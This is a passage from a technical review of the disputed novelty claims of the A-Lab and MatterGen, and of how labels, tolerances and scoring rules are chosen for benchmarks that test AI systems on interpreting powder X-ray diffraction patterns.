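Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London who co-wrote the critique, raised his first objections on social media within days of the A-Lab paper's publication. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023: "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" (quoted in Chemistry World). He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what a person could do with its data. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he also gave new evidence in the post that the products contained the right ingredients.

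This answers the complaint that the fits were crude, but not the more serious objection that they did not support the claims. Evidence about the elements cannot show whether they are ordered. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told Chemistry World that the A-Lab's approach was interesting but seemed better suited to molecular compounds, whose crystal structures change completely when their composition does.

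*Nature* published the correction in January 2026. The team changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials" and said that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform. They also refined all the patterns again by hand, and *Nature* had reviewers assess the results. Szymanski and colleagues report that the platform had reached the right conclusion for 36 of 40 compounds and that diffraction alone could not settle the other four.

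### What the published counts refer to

| Count | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 41 of 58 | Original paper, 2023 | Every target that the A-Lab reported making without human help |
| 43 of 58 | Original paper, 2023 | The 41, plus Mg₃NiO₄ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, which needed human help |
| 36 of 58 | Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | The 43, minus seven "partial successes" in which the target made up less than half of the product |
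| 40 of 57 | Correction, 2026 | The 41, minus Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which was in the training data by mistake |
| 36 of 57 | Correction, 2026 | The 40, minus the four inconclusive compounds |
| 38 of 57 | Corrected paper, 2026 | These 36, plus the two that needed human help |

The number 36 appears twice by coincidence. Leeman and colleagues' 36 includes the two compounds made with human help and leaves out the partial successes. The corrected 36 excludes those two compounds and must include at least three of the partial successes, because otherwise only 33 compounds would be left to confirm. A "success" in the corrected count therefore means the sample contains the target, possibly as a minor component. Leeman and colleagues consider even a 50% threshold unusual in solid-state chemistry, where researchers normally try to purify a new material before they report it.

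Leeman and colleagues give the original success rate with human help as 78%, but 43 successes out of 58 targets is 74%. The 78% figure matches 43 out of 55, which leaves out three targets whose computed stability the team no longer trusted.

### What the two sides still dispute

The two sides still disagree about what counts as making a target, but they no longer disagree much about novelty. Szymanski and colleagues now acknowledge earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets.

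For the manual re-analysis, the team checked whether any known phase other than the target could account for the target's peaks. They say that in all 36 cases they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. This is close to the comparison Leeman and colleagues asked for, but the target can be a disordered version of the predicted material. If that version is a known compound, a good fit confirms the A-Lab's success and also supports the critics' view that the laboratory made something known.

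The team defends this rule by arguing that an ordered database entry may represent a material that is partly disordered in practice. Leeman and colleagues reject this because ordering can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. Accepting disordered products is reasonable if an evaluation tests whether an AI system can find a recipe for a given composition, but if it tests whether the system predicted a structure correctly, accepting them gives credit for a failed prediction.

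For other compounds, the two sides disagree about which phases are in the sample. Leeman and colleagues attributed the diffraction pattern reported for K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ to a mixture of chromium oxide and K₂Ti₂(PO₄)₃, a known phosphate without chromium. If they are right, the chromium never entered the phosphate, and the A-Lab did not make even a disordered version of the target. Measuring the chromium in individual grains could settle this. The critique came out almost two years before the correction, so it does not cover the re-analysis.

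The earlier reports also allow a more revealing calculation. In the updated supplementary information, Szymanski and colleagues list what they found in the literature for each of the 57 targets. Counting the entries gives:

| Original outcome, including human help | Same or related composition reported before | No earlier report found |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 38 | 4 |
| Not made | 6 | 9 |

The laboratory was originally credited with making 86% of the targets that had an earlier report and only 31% of those without one. The numbers of targets are small and some of the matches are loose, but the difference is expected, because an earlier report usually means somebody has already made something similar.

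Evidence for the four compounds without an earlier report is also weak. Leeman and colleagues judged the fits for KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄ too poor to show anything. The fourth, CaNi(PO₃)₄, has a calculated pattern almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate without calcium. To measure how well a system can make unknown materials, evaluators should report these targets separately, because a single success rate mostly reflects the easier ones.

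### MatterGen's test compound

MatterGen, a generative model from Microsoft, turns random arrangements of atoms into crystals step by step, and users can ask for crystals with a particular property. To test it, Microsoft's researchers heated chromium metal with tantalum oxide to make one of its proposals, TaCr₂O₆. They reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the product was a disordered version of the predicted crystal, Ta₁/₃Cr₂/₃O₂, in which tantalum and chromium share sites. They measured its bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, at 169 gigapascals, within 20% of the value they had asked for.

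*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) argues that this material was already known. Chemists first reported a disordered tantalum–chromium oxide with equal amounts of the two metals, Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂, in 1971, and others solved its structure in 1972. The two sets of published coordinates look different because the researchers described the crystal in different orientations. After a 90° rotation, the oxygen positions differ by 0.008 of the cell edge, which is less than the measurement uncertainty. The cell lengths differ by at most 0.6%.

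The materials could still differ in composition, so Juelsholt refitted Microsoft's published pattern. The original refinement had set the atoms' thermal vibration to zero, which is physically impossible and, as the previous section explained, can distort the fitted site occupancies. With realistic vibration, Juelsholt obtained a better fit and a composition closer to the known compound:

| | Microsoft's refinement | Juelsholt's refinement |
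|---|---|---|
| Tantalum share of the metal sites | 0.33 | 0.43 ± 0.02 |
| Chromium oxide impurity, by weight | 2% | 10% |
| χ² (the square of the goodness of fit) | 3.60 | 1.51 |

The two results imply similar overall compositions. With the chromium in the impurity included, Microsoft's figures give 2.1 chromium atoms for each tantalum atom in the whole sample, and Juelsholt's give 1.8. Both are near the 2 that the target formula requires, so it would be hard to tell them apart with an elemental analysis of the whole powder. Measuring the composition of individual grains would be a better test. Juelsholt also had to assume a correction for the instrument because Microsoft had not published its details, and acknowledges that the new composition could also be wrong. But even with vibration fixed at a much smaller value, the tantalum share came out at 0.41.

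The paper's subtitle, which says that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", goes further than the details support. The disordered 1972 structure was in the reference set that Microsoft used to check for novelty. Juelsholt's examples from the training data are three ordered TaCrO₄ crystals, which contain equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. The material MatterGen proposed has twice as much chromium as tantalum, and Juelsholt agrees that nobody had reported that exact composition. A program like StructureMatcher, which compares compositions first, would classify the two materials as different regardless of how their axes were drawn.

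The case against novelty therefore depends on how one treats solid solutions. Tantalum–chromium oxides keep the same basic structure from pure CrO₂ up to a tantalum share of about 0.65, so the proposed material lies well inside a known series. Juelsholt would accept a new composition in such a series as a significant prediction if it came from an unexplored region or if its exact composition gave it an especially useful property. The proposed material fails the first condition because the series is well known. It also seems to fail the second, because Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂ has a higher bulk modulus, 181 gigapascals. Juelsholt treats this as a comparison of hardness, which is a related but different property, but the comparison is still fair because Microsoft measured bulk modulus.

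Microsoft's researchers had reported that the product was disordered, acknowledged that several of MatterGen's iron oxides were probably ordered versions of known disordered ones, and published the data that made the re-analysis possible. Juelsholt did not contact them before publishing. Apart from those iron oxides, Juelsholt found no other known compounds among MatterGen's public predictions. The case therefore shows that the novelty check can fail, but it provides little evidence of how often it does.

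### Why disorder produces false novelty

Both disputes involve the same mismatch between calculations and experiments. DFT needs a whole atom on every site, so researchers represent a disordered solid by choosing a larger cell and assigning an element to each site. A cell with 16 metal sites, eight for each of two metals, has 12,870 possible arrangements. Many are equivalent by symmetry, but the rest are different ordered crystals. A novelty check may count each one as new, even if a furnace would produce the same disordered powder every time.

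Small errors in the calculated geometry can exaggerate the difference between the patterns of the ordered and disordered versions. MatterGen's Mn₅Fe₃O₈ has a cell 4.499 Å wide and 8.839 Å tall, so its height is slightly less than twice its width. Its calculated pattern therefore has peaks that the disordered rock-salt version lacks. When Juelsholt made the height exactly double the width, the two patterns became identical. Manganese and iron differ by only one electron, so their ordering itself has almost no effect on the pattern.

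Researchers have had approximate ways of calculating disorder for decades. One puts an imaginary average atom on each shared site, but this can describe the bonding badly. Another, the special quasirandom structure, is an ordered cell chosen so that each atom's surroundings resemble those in a random mixture. More thorough methods calculate many arrangements, which quickly takes a lot of computing time. As far as Leeman and colleagues know, the Materials Project uses none of these methods. Juelsholt expects machine learning to reduce the computation such calculations need.

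The same concern applies to GNoME, whose 2.2 million predictions are far too many for people to inspect. Leeman and colleagues saw similar problems in the small part of the database they examined, and note that the GNoME paper does not mention compositional disorder. Juelsholt cites a 2024 critique by the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri for the same weakness in earlier AI systems. The two-thirds figure from the A-Lab is not a good estimate for GNoME, because the A-Lab's targets were mostly oxides and phosphates containing several metals, many of them similar enough to swap places in the crystal. GNoME's developers worked from a 2021 copy of the ICSD, however, and chemists have since made some of the compounds it predicted. Leeman and colleagues accept these as valid predictions.

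### A checklist for a novelty claim

The checks below combine Leeman and colleagues' recommendations with lessons from the individual compounds. Researchers can do the first four before making a sample.

| Check | Case that shows the need for it |
|---|---|
| State what the material is new compared with, and on what date | CaFe₂P₂O₉ was unpublished when the A-Lab team submitted its paper and known by the time the paper appeared |
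| Search the literature as well as databases | A 2007 paper describes AgMnO₂, but the ICSD did not have its structure until 2021 |
| Search for disordered versions and nearby compositions | Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂ was in MatterGen's reference set |
| Find the feature that would distinguish the new material from known ones, and make sure the measurement covers it | The ordering peak of MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ was outside the A-Lab's scan |
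| Fit known phases, including starting materials and by-products, as carefully as the new one | Four known phases fit the Ba₂ZrSnO₆ pattern better than the target does |
| Report any change to the predicted structure made after the measurement | The A-Lab team fitted Mg₃NiO₄ with a disordered structure |
| Check that the fitted values are physically possible | The atoms in Microsoft's refinement did not vibrate |
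| Measure the composition of the phase itself, and check that the elements in all the phases add up | The two refinements of the tantalum–chromium oxide disagree about where the chromium is |

Software can do some of these checks, such as searching for nearby compositions or flagging fits that give atoms zero vibration. Choosing which alternatives to fit is harder to automate because it takes knowledge of what could plausibly form in the furnace. Besides pass and fail, a grader needs an "inconclusive" verdict for cases where the checks rule out neither a known material nor a new one, as happened with four of the A-Lab's compounds. Such samples need another kind of measurement.

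## Where the labels of a benchmark come from

The A-Lab team needed two years and a second analysis by hand to settle what 36 of its samples contained. A benchmark for reading diffraction patterns needs dozens or hundreds of labels, so its developers have to find them more quickly. These labels come from four main sources.

| Source of labels | What it costs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns simulated from known structures | Computing time, so millions are affordable | The label is right, but the pattern is cleaner than a real one |
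| Samples of known composition | Buying, weighing, mixing and scanning each powder | The powder may change after weighing, and it contains only materials that chemists already have |
| Expert interpretations of measured patterns | Specialists' time, or a licence for a database of their results | Experts disagree, and often nobody can tell who is right |
| Questions with written answers | Writing and checking the questions | A model may know the answer and still be unable to do the analysis |

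### Simulated patterns and pXRD-Bench

To make a simulated problem, a developer calculates the diffraction pattern of a known crystal structure and hides the structure from the AI system. The hidden structure is the label, and it is correct because the pattern was calculated from it, even if nobody has ever made the crystal. *PXRD-Bench* (Woo, Segal and colleagues, 2026) pairs about 4.2 million structures with simulated patterns in this way. It is a different benchmark from the pXRD-Bench of Chen and colleagues.

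pXRD-Bench has 200 problems. The AI system receives the proportions of the elements, the X-ray wavelength and the pattern, and has to return the complete crystal structure. The last four columns of the table give the number of structures recovered.

| Category | Problems | What they contain | Model alone | With code and a database | With diffraction software | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
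| Representative | 30 | Typical Materials Project crystals | 15 | 25 | 22 | 27 |
| Challenge | 30 | Rare symmetry, crowded peaks, large cells and similar difficulties | 6 | 14 | 12 | 22 |
| Polymorph | 40 | 20 pairs of crystals with the same formula | 9 | 21 | 24 | 28 |
| Substitution | 25 | Known structures with chemically similar elements swapped in | 11 | 15 | 20 | 19 |
| Ordered decoration | 25 | Known structures with elements placed on their sites in a new order | 6 | 12 | 16 | 21 |
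| Wyckoff enumeration | 25 | New arrangements generated from symmetry rules | 2 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Crystal search | 25 | New arrangements from a computer search using a learned potential | 5 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Total | 200 | | 54 (27%) | 104 (52%) | 114 (57%) | 138 (69%) |

The solver in all four columns is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first, it received the pattern as text and answered without tools. In the second, it could write and run code and search a database of 62,098 structures, which contained only seven of the 200 answers. The third column adds two crystallography programs, GSAS-II for refinement and DICVOL14 for finding the unit cell from the peak positions. The fourth adds a 139-word instruction sheet and a simpler interface to DICVOL14. A second agent wrote both after comparing the solver's attempts at 50 practice problems with the correct answers.

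For comparison, the best specialised model, PXRDGen, recovered 32% of the structures on its first attempt, although Chen and colleagues also gave it the number of atoms in the cell. On a subset of 20 problems, the fully equipped agent's success rate rose from 69% with one attempt to 90% when success on any of eight attempts counted.

The instruction sheet explains which files count as answers and warns that a structure with averaged or disordered sites is a different answer from an ordered one, but it gives no advice on how to solve a structure. Chen and colleagues attribute a significant part of the last gain to this sort of guidance about the task and its grader. The guidance is good for a benchmark whose labels are ordered structures, but in a laboratory it would encourage an agent to claim atomic ordering that the pattern cannot support. That was the most common error Leeman and colleagues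 found in the A-Lab's results.

Chen and colleagues deliberately took the first 100 structures from data that several of the specialised models had seen in training. The other 100 do not appear in an index of about 3.3 million public records. The fully equipped agent recovered 77 of the first group and 61 of the second, so it can often solve structures that it could not have looked up. Nobody has shown that the crystals in the second group are stable or possible to make. Their labels are still correct, but the problems may not resemble those posed by materials that have actually been synthesised.

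### What simulated patterns leave out

The patterns in pXRD-Bench are also cleaner than laboratory ones. Chen and colleagues assume X-rays of a single wavelength, randomly oriented grains one micrometre across, a sample at exactly the right height and no background. They calculate each pattern from 5° to 90° in steps of 0.01°, scale the highest peak to 5,000 counts and add random noise.

A typical copper source emits two wavelengths, 1.5406 Å and 1.5444 Å. By Bragg's law, this splits a peak at 90° into two about 0.3° apart. *opXRD* (Hollarek, Schopmans and colleagues, 2025) lists other effects that simulations often neglect, including preferred orientation, crystal defects, internal stress, heat and fluorescence. Peak shapes also vary from one instrument to another. A simulation can include any of these effects, but its developer has to decide how strong to make them.

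Methods that do well on simulated patterns often do much worse on measured ones, as Gan Jiang did on the laboratory patterns in opXRD. Woo and colleagues compared several structure-generating models under the same conditions. They trained each model on their simulated patterns, excluding any structure that matched a measured test case, then tested it on 100 mineral patterns from RRUFF and 83 patterns from opXRD. They also gave every model the exact composition.

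| Model | Simulated patterns | RRUFF | opXRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bragglite | 76.5% | 44.2% | 23.6% |
| PXRDGen | 62.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| RealPXRD-Solver | 60.5% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| XRDiff | 48.6% | 8.2% | 9.2% |
| Crystalite, which receives no pattern | 30.5% | 16.2% | 11.1% |

Crystalite predicts a structure from the composition alone, yet it beat PXRDGen and XRDiff on both sets of measured diffraction patterns. When Woo and colleagues trained the models on the smaller MP-20 dataset, Crystalite recovered 39.2% of the RRUFF structures, more than any of the four earlier models that used the pattern. Only their own model, Bragglite, did better, with 52.4%. If a compound has only one common structure, its formula is nearly enough to identify that structure. An evaluator should therefore also test a model that isn't given the pattern, and count only the improvement over its score as evidence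 that a model uses the pattern.

The polymorph pairs in pXRD-Bench offer another check, because each formula has two correct structures, and an agent that always gave the same one would recover at most half of them. The fully equipped agent recovered 28 of the 40 structures, so it must have got both right in at least eight of the 20 pairs.

Adding noise and distortions can make simulated patterns more realistic. In tests by Woo and colleagues, this improved Bragglite's results on RRUFF but generally lowered its score on simulated patterns. Someone who chose a version by its score on simulated patterns could easily pick the one that works worst in a laboratory.

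Realistic noise for one collection may also be wrong for another. *Learning Lattice Parameters from Powder X-Ray Diffraction Data Using Invariants* (2026) describes models that predict the size of the unit cell. Using noise based on the French part of opXRD and replacing the full pattern with a list of peaks together cut the average error in cell length on that collection from 68.8% to 25.0%. But on RRUFF, the best model was the one trained with noise based on RRUFF. *XRDiff* (2026) also finds that lists of peaks transfer better than full patterns, although its models recovered only 13–16% of the RRUFF structures on the first attempt.

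Models can also be trained on real patterns, but few of these are labelled. *Diagnosing and narrowing the simulation-to-real gap in powder X-ray diffraction* (2026) describes a classifier fine-tuned on 730 RRUFF patterns to sort crystals into broad symmetry families called crystal systems. Its accuracy was about 50% (confidence interval 43% to 56%) on 251 held-out test patterns. Always naming the most common system would score 33%. The classifier's accuracy was 63% on the 146 patterns used to choose its final version, which is why an evaluator should never report a score from patterns that helped select the model.

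Mixtures are even harder. Woo and colleagues tested Bragglite on 21 measured two-phase samples, giving it the elements in each sample and the number of atoms in each cell. It recovered both structures on the first attempt for four of the samples (19%).

### The shortage of labelled measurements

Large collections of measured patterns exist, but few patterns have usable labels. opXRD contains 92,552 patterns from six institutions. Hollarek and colleagues report that 2,179 have some structural information and just over 900 have the atoms' positions. About three quarters of the collection comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Instruments there recorded some samples hundreds or thousands of times as the samples changed, and many of the resulting patterns are nearly identical.

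| Collection | Measured patterns | Labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| opXRD | 92,552 | Some structural information for 2,179 | Free |
| RRUFF | 1,290 | Composition and unit cell, but no atomic positions | Free |
| Powder Diffraction File | 20,800 | Atomic positions for about half | From $6,265 a year |
| Linus Pauling File | 21,700 | Full structures | From €2,200 a year |

Hollarek and colleagues gave these figures in 2025. The publisher of the Powder Diffraction File prohibits training machine-learning models on it. Its measured patterns probably overlap heavily with those in the Linus Pauling File, so a developer who paid for both might gain little.

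Even the labelled patterns need a lot of cleaning. In *InformedXRD*, Friedman, Baggett and colleagues (2026) built benchmarks for predicting a crystal's symmetry. They wanted each pattern to have one clear label, the right wavelength and a complete range of angles. They also removed exact copies and rejected groups of identical patterns whose labels conflicted. For RRUFF, they dropped whole families of minerals whose patterns were inconsistent with one another. They kept 473 of the 1,981 RRUFF scans they started with, and 98 of opXRD's 92,552 patterns.

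Filtering out inconsistent patterns may also remove the difficult samples that a laboratory would most like help with. Friedman and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for choosing RRUFF subsets by hand and losing the hardest cases. Their own filters could have a similar effect, but they have published the code and the list of patterns, so others can check.

A label can also be more precise than the measurement justifies. Most developers of symmetry classifiers use the 230 space groups as labels, although missing peaks can only narrow the choice to one of 99 larger groups. Friedman and colleagues scored one model's predictions both ways. The model was right 15.2% of the time with 230 labels and 18.5% with 99, because some of its apparent mistakes were between space groups with the same missing peaks.

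Another problem is that some labels are much more common than others. In the 98 opXRD patterns, one symmetry group is so common that always guessing it would score 22.4%, better than any of the six models tested on them. Shuffling the labels can show how much a model's score depends on the patterns themselves. Friedman and colleagues took one model's five best guesses for each of the 473 RRUFF patterns and found the correct group among them 50.7% of the time. When they randomly reassigned the correct labels among the patterns, the average score was still 48.5%. Only about two percentage points of the model's score therefore depended on the particular pattern, and the rest came from guessing common groups.

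### Samples of known composition

A chemist who weighs out two pure powders and mixes them knows what the sample contains without interpreting a diffraction pattern. The label can still be wrong if the powder changes afterwards, as Brady's salts did when students ground them.

The starting powders may also be partly glassy. A standard refinement does not account for glass, so its result can differ from the weighed fractions even when the fit is excellent. Laboratories deal with this by adding a certified reference material, a powder whose properties a standards agency has measured and guaranteed. NIST, the US standards agency, sells one made of aluminium oxide that is about 99% crystalline.

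Suppose a chemist adds 20 grams of a fully crystalline standard to 80 grams of sample, and refinement puts the standard at 25% of the crystalline material. The crystalline material must then weigh 20/0.25 = 80 grams, of which 60 grams came from the sample. The other 20 grams, a quarter of the sample, are not crystalline.

Weighed mixtures can also be used to test the experts. The International Union of Crystallography organised a round robin, in which many laboratories analysed the same samples. The first set was eight mixtures of the same three compounds, chosen to be easy to analyse. According to the organisers' 2001 report, the laboratories still differed greatly in how well they measured the proportions. The causes included mistakes with refinement software and excessive corrections for the way grains absorb X-rays. Many participants gave no estimate of their uncertainty.

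If the same laboratories had supplied the labels for a benchmark, an AI system could have lost marks for giving the right proportions. An evaluator who knows the weighed fractions can detect the human analysts' mistakes and compare them with the AI system's. Wu and Sun use patterns from this round robin in XRD-Bench and score answers against the weighed fractions. The ten language models they tested averaged 33.0 out of 100 on questions about the amount of each phase, and the best scored 68.2.

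The main limitation of weighed mixtures is that chemists can make them only from materials they already have. Such mixtures can test whether a system identifies and measures known phases, including small impurities, but not whether it would recognise a material that nobody has made before.

### How far experts differ on identical data

The best available label for a newly made powder is usually a specialist's interpretation. The clearest evidence of how much specialists' interpretations can differ comes from another measurement, the surface area of porous materials. A laboratory cools the material, adds a gas such as nitrogen in small steps, and records how much sticks to the surface at each pressure, which gives a curve called an adsorption isotherm.

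Analysts usually convert the curve into an area with the Brunauer–Emmett–Teller (BET) equation:

p / [n(p₀ − p)] = 1/(nₘC) + [(C − 1)/(nₘC)] × p/p₀

Here n is the amount of gas on the surface at pressure p, and p₀ is the pressure at which the gas condenses into a liquid. C depends on how strongly the gas sticks, and nₘ is the amount that would cover the surface in a single layer. A plot of the left side against p/p₀ should be a straight line, and its slope and intercept add up to 1/nₘ.

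Real plots are straight over only part of their length, and the analyst has to choose which part to use. Suppose one choice gives a slope and intercept that add up to 0.100 grams per millimole, and another gives 0.125. The single layer then holds 10 or 8 millimoles per gram. A nitrogen molecule covers about 0.162 square nanometres, so the same data give an area of 976 or 780 square metres per gram.

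Osterrieth, Rampersad, Madden and colleagues (2022), in *How Reproducible are Surface Areas Calculated from the BET Equation?*, gave the same 18 measured isotherms to 61 laboratories, so differences in samples or instruments could not explain the spread in the surface areas they calculated. The team concluded that the calculation itself causes reproducibility problems in both universities and industry.

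To address this, Osterrieth and colleagues wrote a program called BETSI, which extends an established set of rules for choosing which part of the curve to use. If everyone used it, everyone would get the same area from the same isotherm. This consistency would help in comparing materials, but the labels could still be wrong, because the BET method dates from the 1930s and was meant for open surfaces, while many of the materials chemists now study have tiny pores.

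Reading a diffraction pattern involves more choices than calculating a surface area, and the A-Lab dispute showed that specialists can disagree about these choices too. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat published expert analyses as ground truth. They could report that Claude Opus 5 fitted 15 measured tungstate patterns more closely than GPT-5.6 Sol (an average Rwp of 6.3% compared with 7.9%), but without ground truth they could not say whether it had identified more of the phases correctly.

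The same difficulty affects results from newer models. Chen and colleagues cite 2026 work by Periodic Labs, which reported that models interpreted measured mixtures better after further training and with more computing time per pattern. Periodic Neon beat GPT-6 Astra on the company's own benchmark, so the significance of that result depends on where the benchmark's labels came from. For example, if the company's specialists wrote the labels, a model trained on those specialists' work would have an advantage.

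A benchmark developer can reduce the risk by asking several specialists to label each pattern independently and publishing their disagreements along with the majority answer. This multiplies the cost, but without it nobody can tell whether the other 20% of answers from a system that scores 80% are wrong or only differ from one person's judgement.

### Errors in structure databases

Structure databases are also collections of expert interpretations, and some entries are wrong. The most notorious cases involved fraud. In 2010 the journal *Acta Crystallographica Section E* announced that it was retracting at least 70 structures. These were made by changing an atom or two in the structure of a real compound and reusing its genuine measurements. Honest mistakes are harder to find, because an entry with slightly wrong atomic positions can still fit the measurements reasonably well.

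The effect of such errors depends on whether a benchmark's patterns are simulated or measured. If a developer simulates a pattern from a faulty structure, the pattern and the label still agree, so the problem remains fair even though the crystal may not exist. If the developer pairs the faulty structure with a measured pattern, a system that finds the true structure will be marked wrong. Most of the complete structures in opXRD carry this risk, because Hollarek and colleagues took them from the Crystallography Open Database, together with the patterns that researchers had used to determine them. The team removed a few files with clearly invalid data, but this would not catch a plausible but wrong structure.

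### Questions and complete analyses

Written questions are the easiest to label and grade. OPENXRD, a benchmark that Wu and Sun describe, has 217 questions about crystallography, and its developers tested 74 models on them. The models did not have to run software or analyse data step by step.

XRD-Bench compares how models perform on 100 questions and on 34 complete analyses, in which a model has to inspect a measured pattern, run the software and hand in files and a report. Software generated 70 of the questions and their answers. Another 20 use patterns from the round robin, and 10 come from the mixtures used to test Dara. Of the 34 complete analyses, 30 use opXRD patterns and four use neutron data supplied as examples with a refinement program.

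Wu and Sun gave all the tasks to ten models, making 1,340 runs in total.

| Model | Questions | Complete analyses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.2 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.8 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2 | 65.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 69.0 | 47.2 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 64.4 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.2 | 73.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 50.6 | 30.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.4 | 27.4 |
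| Gemini 3.1 Pro Low | 36.5 | 57.1 |
| Average | 61.9 | 53.7 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.56, but with only ten models that figure is very uncertain, with a standard 95% interval from slightly below zero to 0.88. The individual results are more informative. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came seventh on the questions and third on the complete analyses, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored almost 22 points lower on the analyses than on the questions. A laboratory that used only the question scores to choose a model for its analyses could choose badly. The eight-point difference between the averages is less informative because the two sets cover different tasks and use different scoring rules.

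Of the 340 runs of complete analyses, 46 failed a check that the model had run the analysis and that its results were physically possible. Another 72 passed that check but left out some of the required output.

Other runs finished smoothly but gave wrong answers. In the indexing tasks, where a model has to find the unit cell from the peak positions, 90% of the runs passed the checks. The scoring formula gives 15% of the weight to the output files, 55% to numerical accuracy and 30% to a judge's opinion of the report. The average indexing run scored 86.2 for its files, 26.9 for accuracy and 33.2 from the judge, for a weighted score of 37.7. These runs would have scored much higher on a benchmark that gave more weight to complete files.

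The written answers also have weaknesses. Ten questions ask whether a proposed change to a refinement is acceptable, and the models averaged only 44.0 on them. The correct answers come from AutoXRD's own rule checker, whose rules forbid adjusting site occupancy and atomic vibration together. A long, clean scan can sometimes separate the two, so a model that accepts the change for that reason might lose marks.

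The labels for the complete analyses are less certain than those for the generated questions. In one example in their paper, Wu and Sun call the reference solution "soft ground truth" and give credit for equivalent answers that the analysis supports. This avoids failing a model for describing the same crystal in another way, but someone has to decide which answers are equivalent. GPT-5.6 Sol made many of these decisions as the judge of the reports, including its own. Wu and Sun limited the judge's share of the score to 30%, and GPT-5.6 Terra finished ahead of Sol on the complete analyses even though Sol was the judge.

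## Choosing a scoring rule and measuring how often it is wrong

XRD-Bench combines several scores for each analysis, while pXRD-Bench checks only whether the proposed crystal matches a hidden one. Every scoring rule used for diffraction produces some false passes and some false fails.

| Rule | Needs a known answer? | A wrong answer it can pass | A right answer it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to a reference structure | Yes | The right arrangement in a cell 15% too long | The true structure, if the reference is wrong |
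| Rwp cut-off | No | A wrong structure with a very flexible background | The true structure with a badly modelled peak shape |
| Physical-validity checks | No | Most wrong structures | A peroxide, whose oxygen atoms really are unusually close together |
| Language-model judge | No | A wrong structure with a convincing analysis | The true structure, if some untested alternative seems possible |
| Weighted combination | Usually | A wrong structure that fits well enough to make up the points | The true structure with a poor fit |

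### How close a match has to be

Chen and colleagues use StructureMatcher's default settings, which allow differences of up to 20% in cell lengths, 5° in angles, and 0.3 times a typical spacing between atoms in atomic positions. That spacing is the cube root of the cell's volume per atom. In table salt it is 2.82 Å, so an atom can be up to 0.85 Å from its correct position.

These limits are loose compared with what diffraction can measure. A model of salt with a cell edge 15% too long (6.49 Å) would pass, although its strongest peak would be at 27.5° instead of 31.7°. Most answers that pass are much better than this. When Chen and colleagues compared the calculated patterns of their agents' answers with those of the hidden structures, the median residual was between 2.4% and 8.8% for matches, depending on the agent, and between 12.6% and 99.4% for the other answers.

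Many researchers use even looser limits of 30% on lengths, 10° on angles and 0.5 on positions. *Crystalite* (2026), which introduces the composition-only model that beat some diffraction models on real patterns, uses these limits. In salt, the position limit of 0.5 equals 1.41 Å, half the distance between neighbouring sodium and chlorine atoms. Woo and colleagues chose the tighter defaults partly to avoid accepting structures that are distorted or have the wrong symmetry.

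The choice of tolerances can also change which model ranks first. Rincón, González and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Assessment of Crystal Structure Prediction*, recomputed the match rates of four structure-generating models under 571 combinations of tolerances. The rates ranged from about 0 to 0.85. CrystalFlow beat DiffCSP in 445 of the combinations and lost in the other 126 (22.1%). But some of the combinations are far from any in use, with angle limits of up to 85°, and at the usual settings CrystalFlow clearly leads, with a match rate of 22.3% against 12.7%. Reporting results at two or three sensible settings would show whether a ranking changes with the tolerances.

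Comparing disordered crystals requires a fourth tolerance, for how much the share of each element at a site can differ. *EP-Flow* (2026), which introduces a model for predicting such crystals, sets it at 0.30. If that limit applies to each element separately, a site that is all magnesium would match one that is three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel. Tightening the limit to 0.01 lowered the model's match rate from 60.8% to 50.1%, so about one match in six depended on the looser limit.

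Scoring against one reference also treats every other answer as wrong. This is a problem when a model is given only a formula, because a model that proposes graphite will fail if the reference is diamond. *All that structure matches does not glitter* (2025) calls the match rate ill-defined for Carbon-24, a popular test set in which every crystal is pure carbon. Rincón and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each prediction with every known polymorph. The problem is smaller in diffraction tasks, because the pattern usually shows which polymorph is in the sample.

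### Checks that need no reference

A grader for a newly made powder has no reference structure, so it has to rely on the measurement and on general chemistry. Physical-validity checks take the least effort but are the weakest option. The basic version that Chen and colleagues use requires a readable file, a cell volume of at least 0.1 cubic ångströms and at least 0.5 Å between atoms. All 1,600 structures from the model Crystalyze passed, but only 351 had the right composition. Stricter limits can reject correct structures. The team's grader for mixtures flags oxygen atoms less than 1.8 Å apart for review instead of rejecting them automatically, because peroxides such as BaO₂ do contain oxygen atoms that close together.

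Rwp is much more useful for comparing answers to the same problem. Chen and colleagues ran their best agent eight times on each of 20 pXRD-Bench problems, which gave 213 candidate structures. They kept each structure fixed and fitted only the scale, a simple background, a small angular offset and the peak width. At least one candidate was correct for 18 of the problems, and in all 18 the candidate with the lowest Rwp was correct. A laboratory should expect a lower success rate, because these were clean simulated patterns of single phases and the team had looked at the same 20 problems while developing its methods.

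Some candidate always has the lowest Rwp, even when every candidate is wrong, as in the other two problems. The grader therefore also needs a way to reject the best candidate, such as a cut-off on Rwp or a language model that reads the analysis. Chen and colleagues built a judge that receives the composition, the pattern, a record of the agent's work and the proposed structures. It then either accepts the answer or calls for another attempt.

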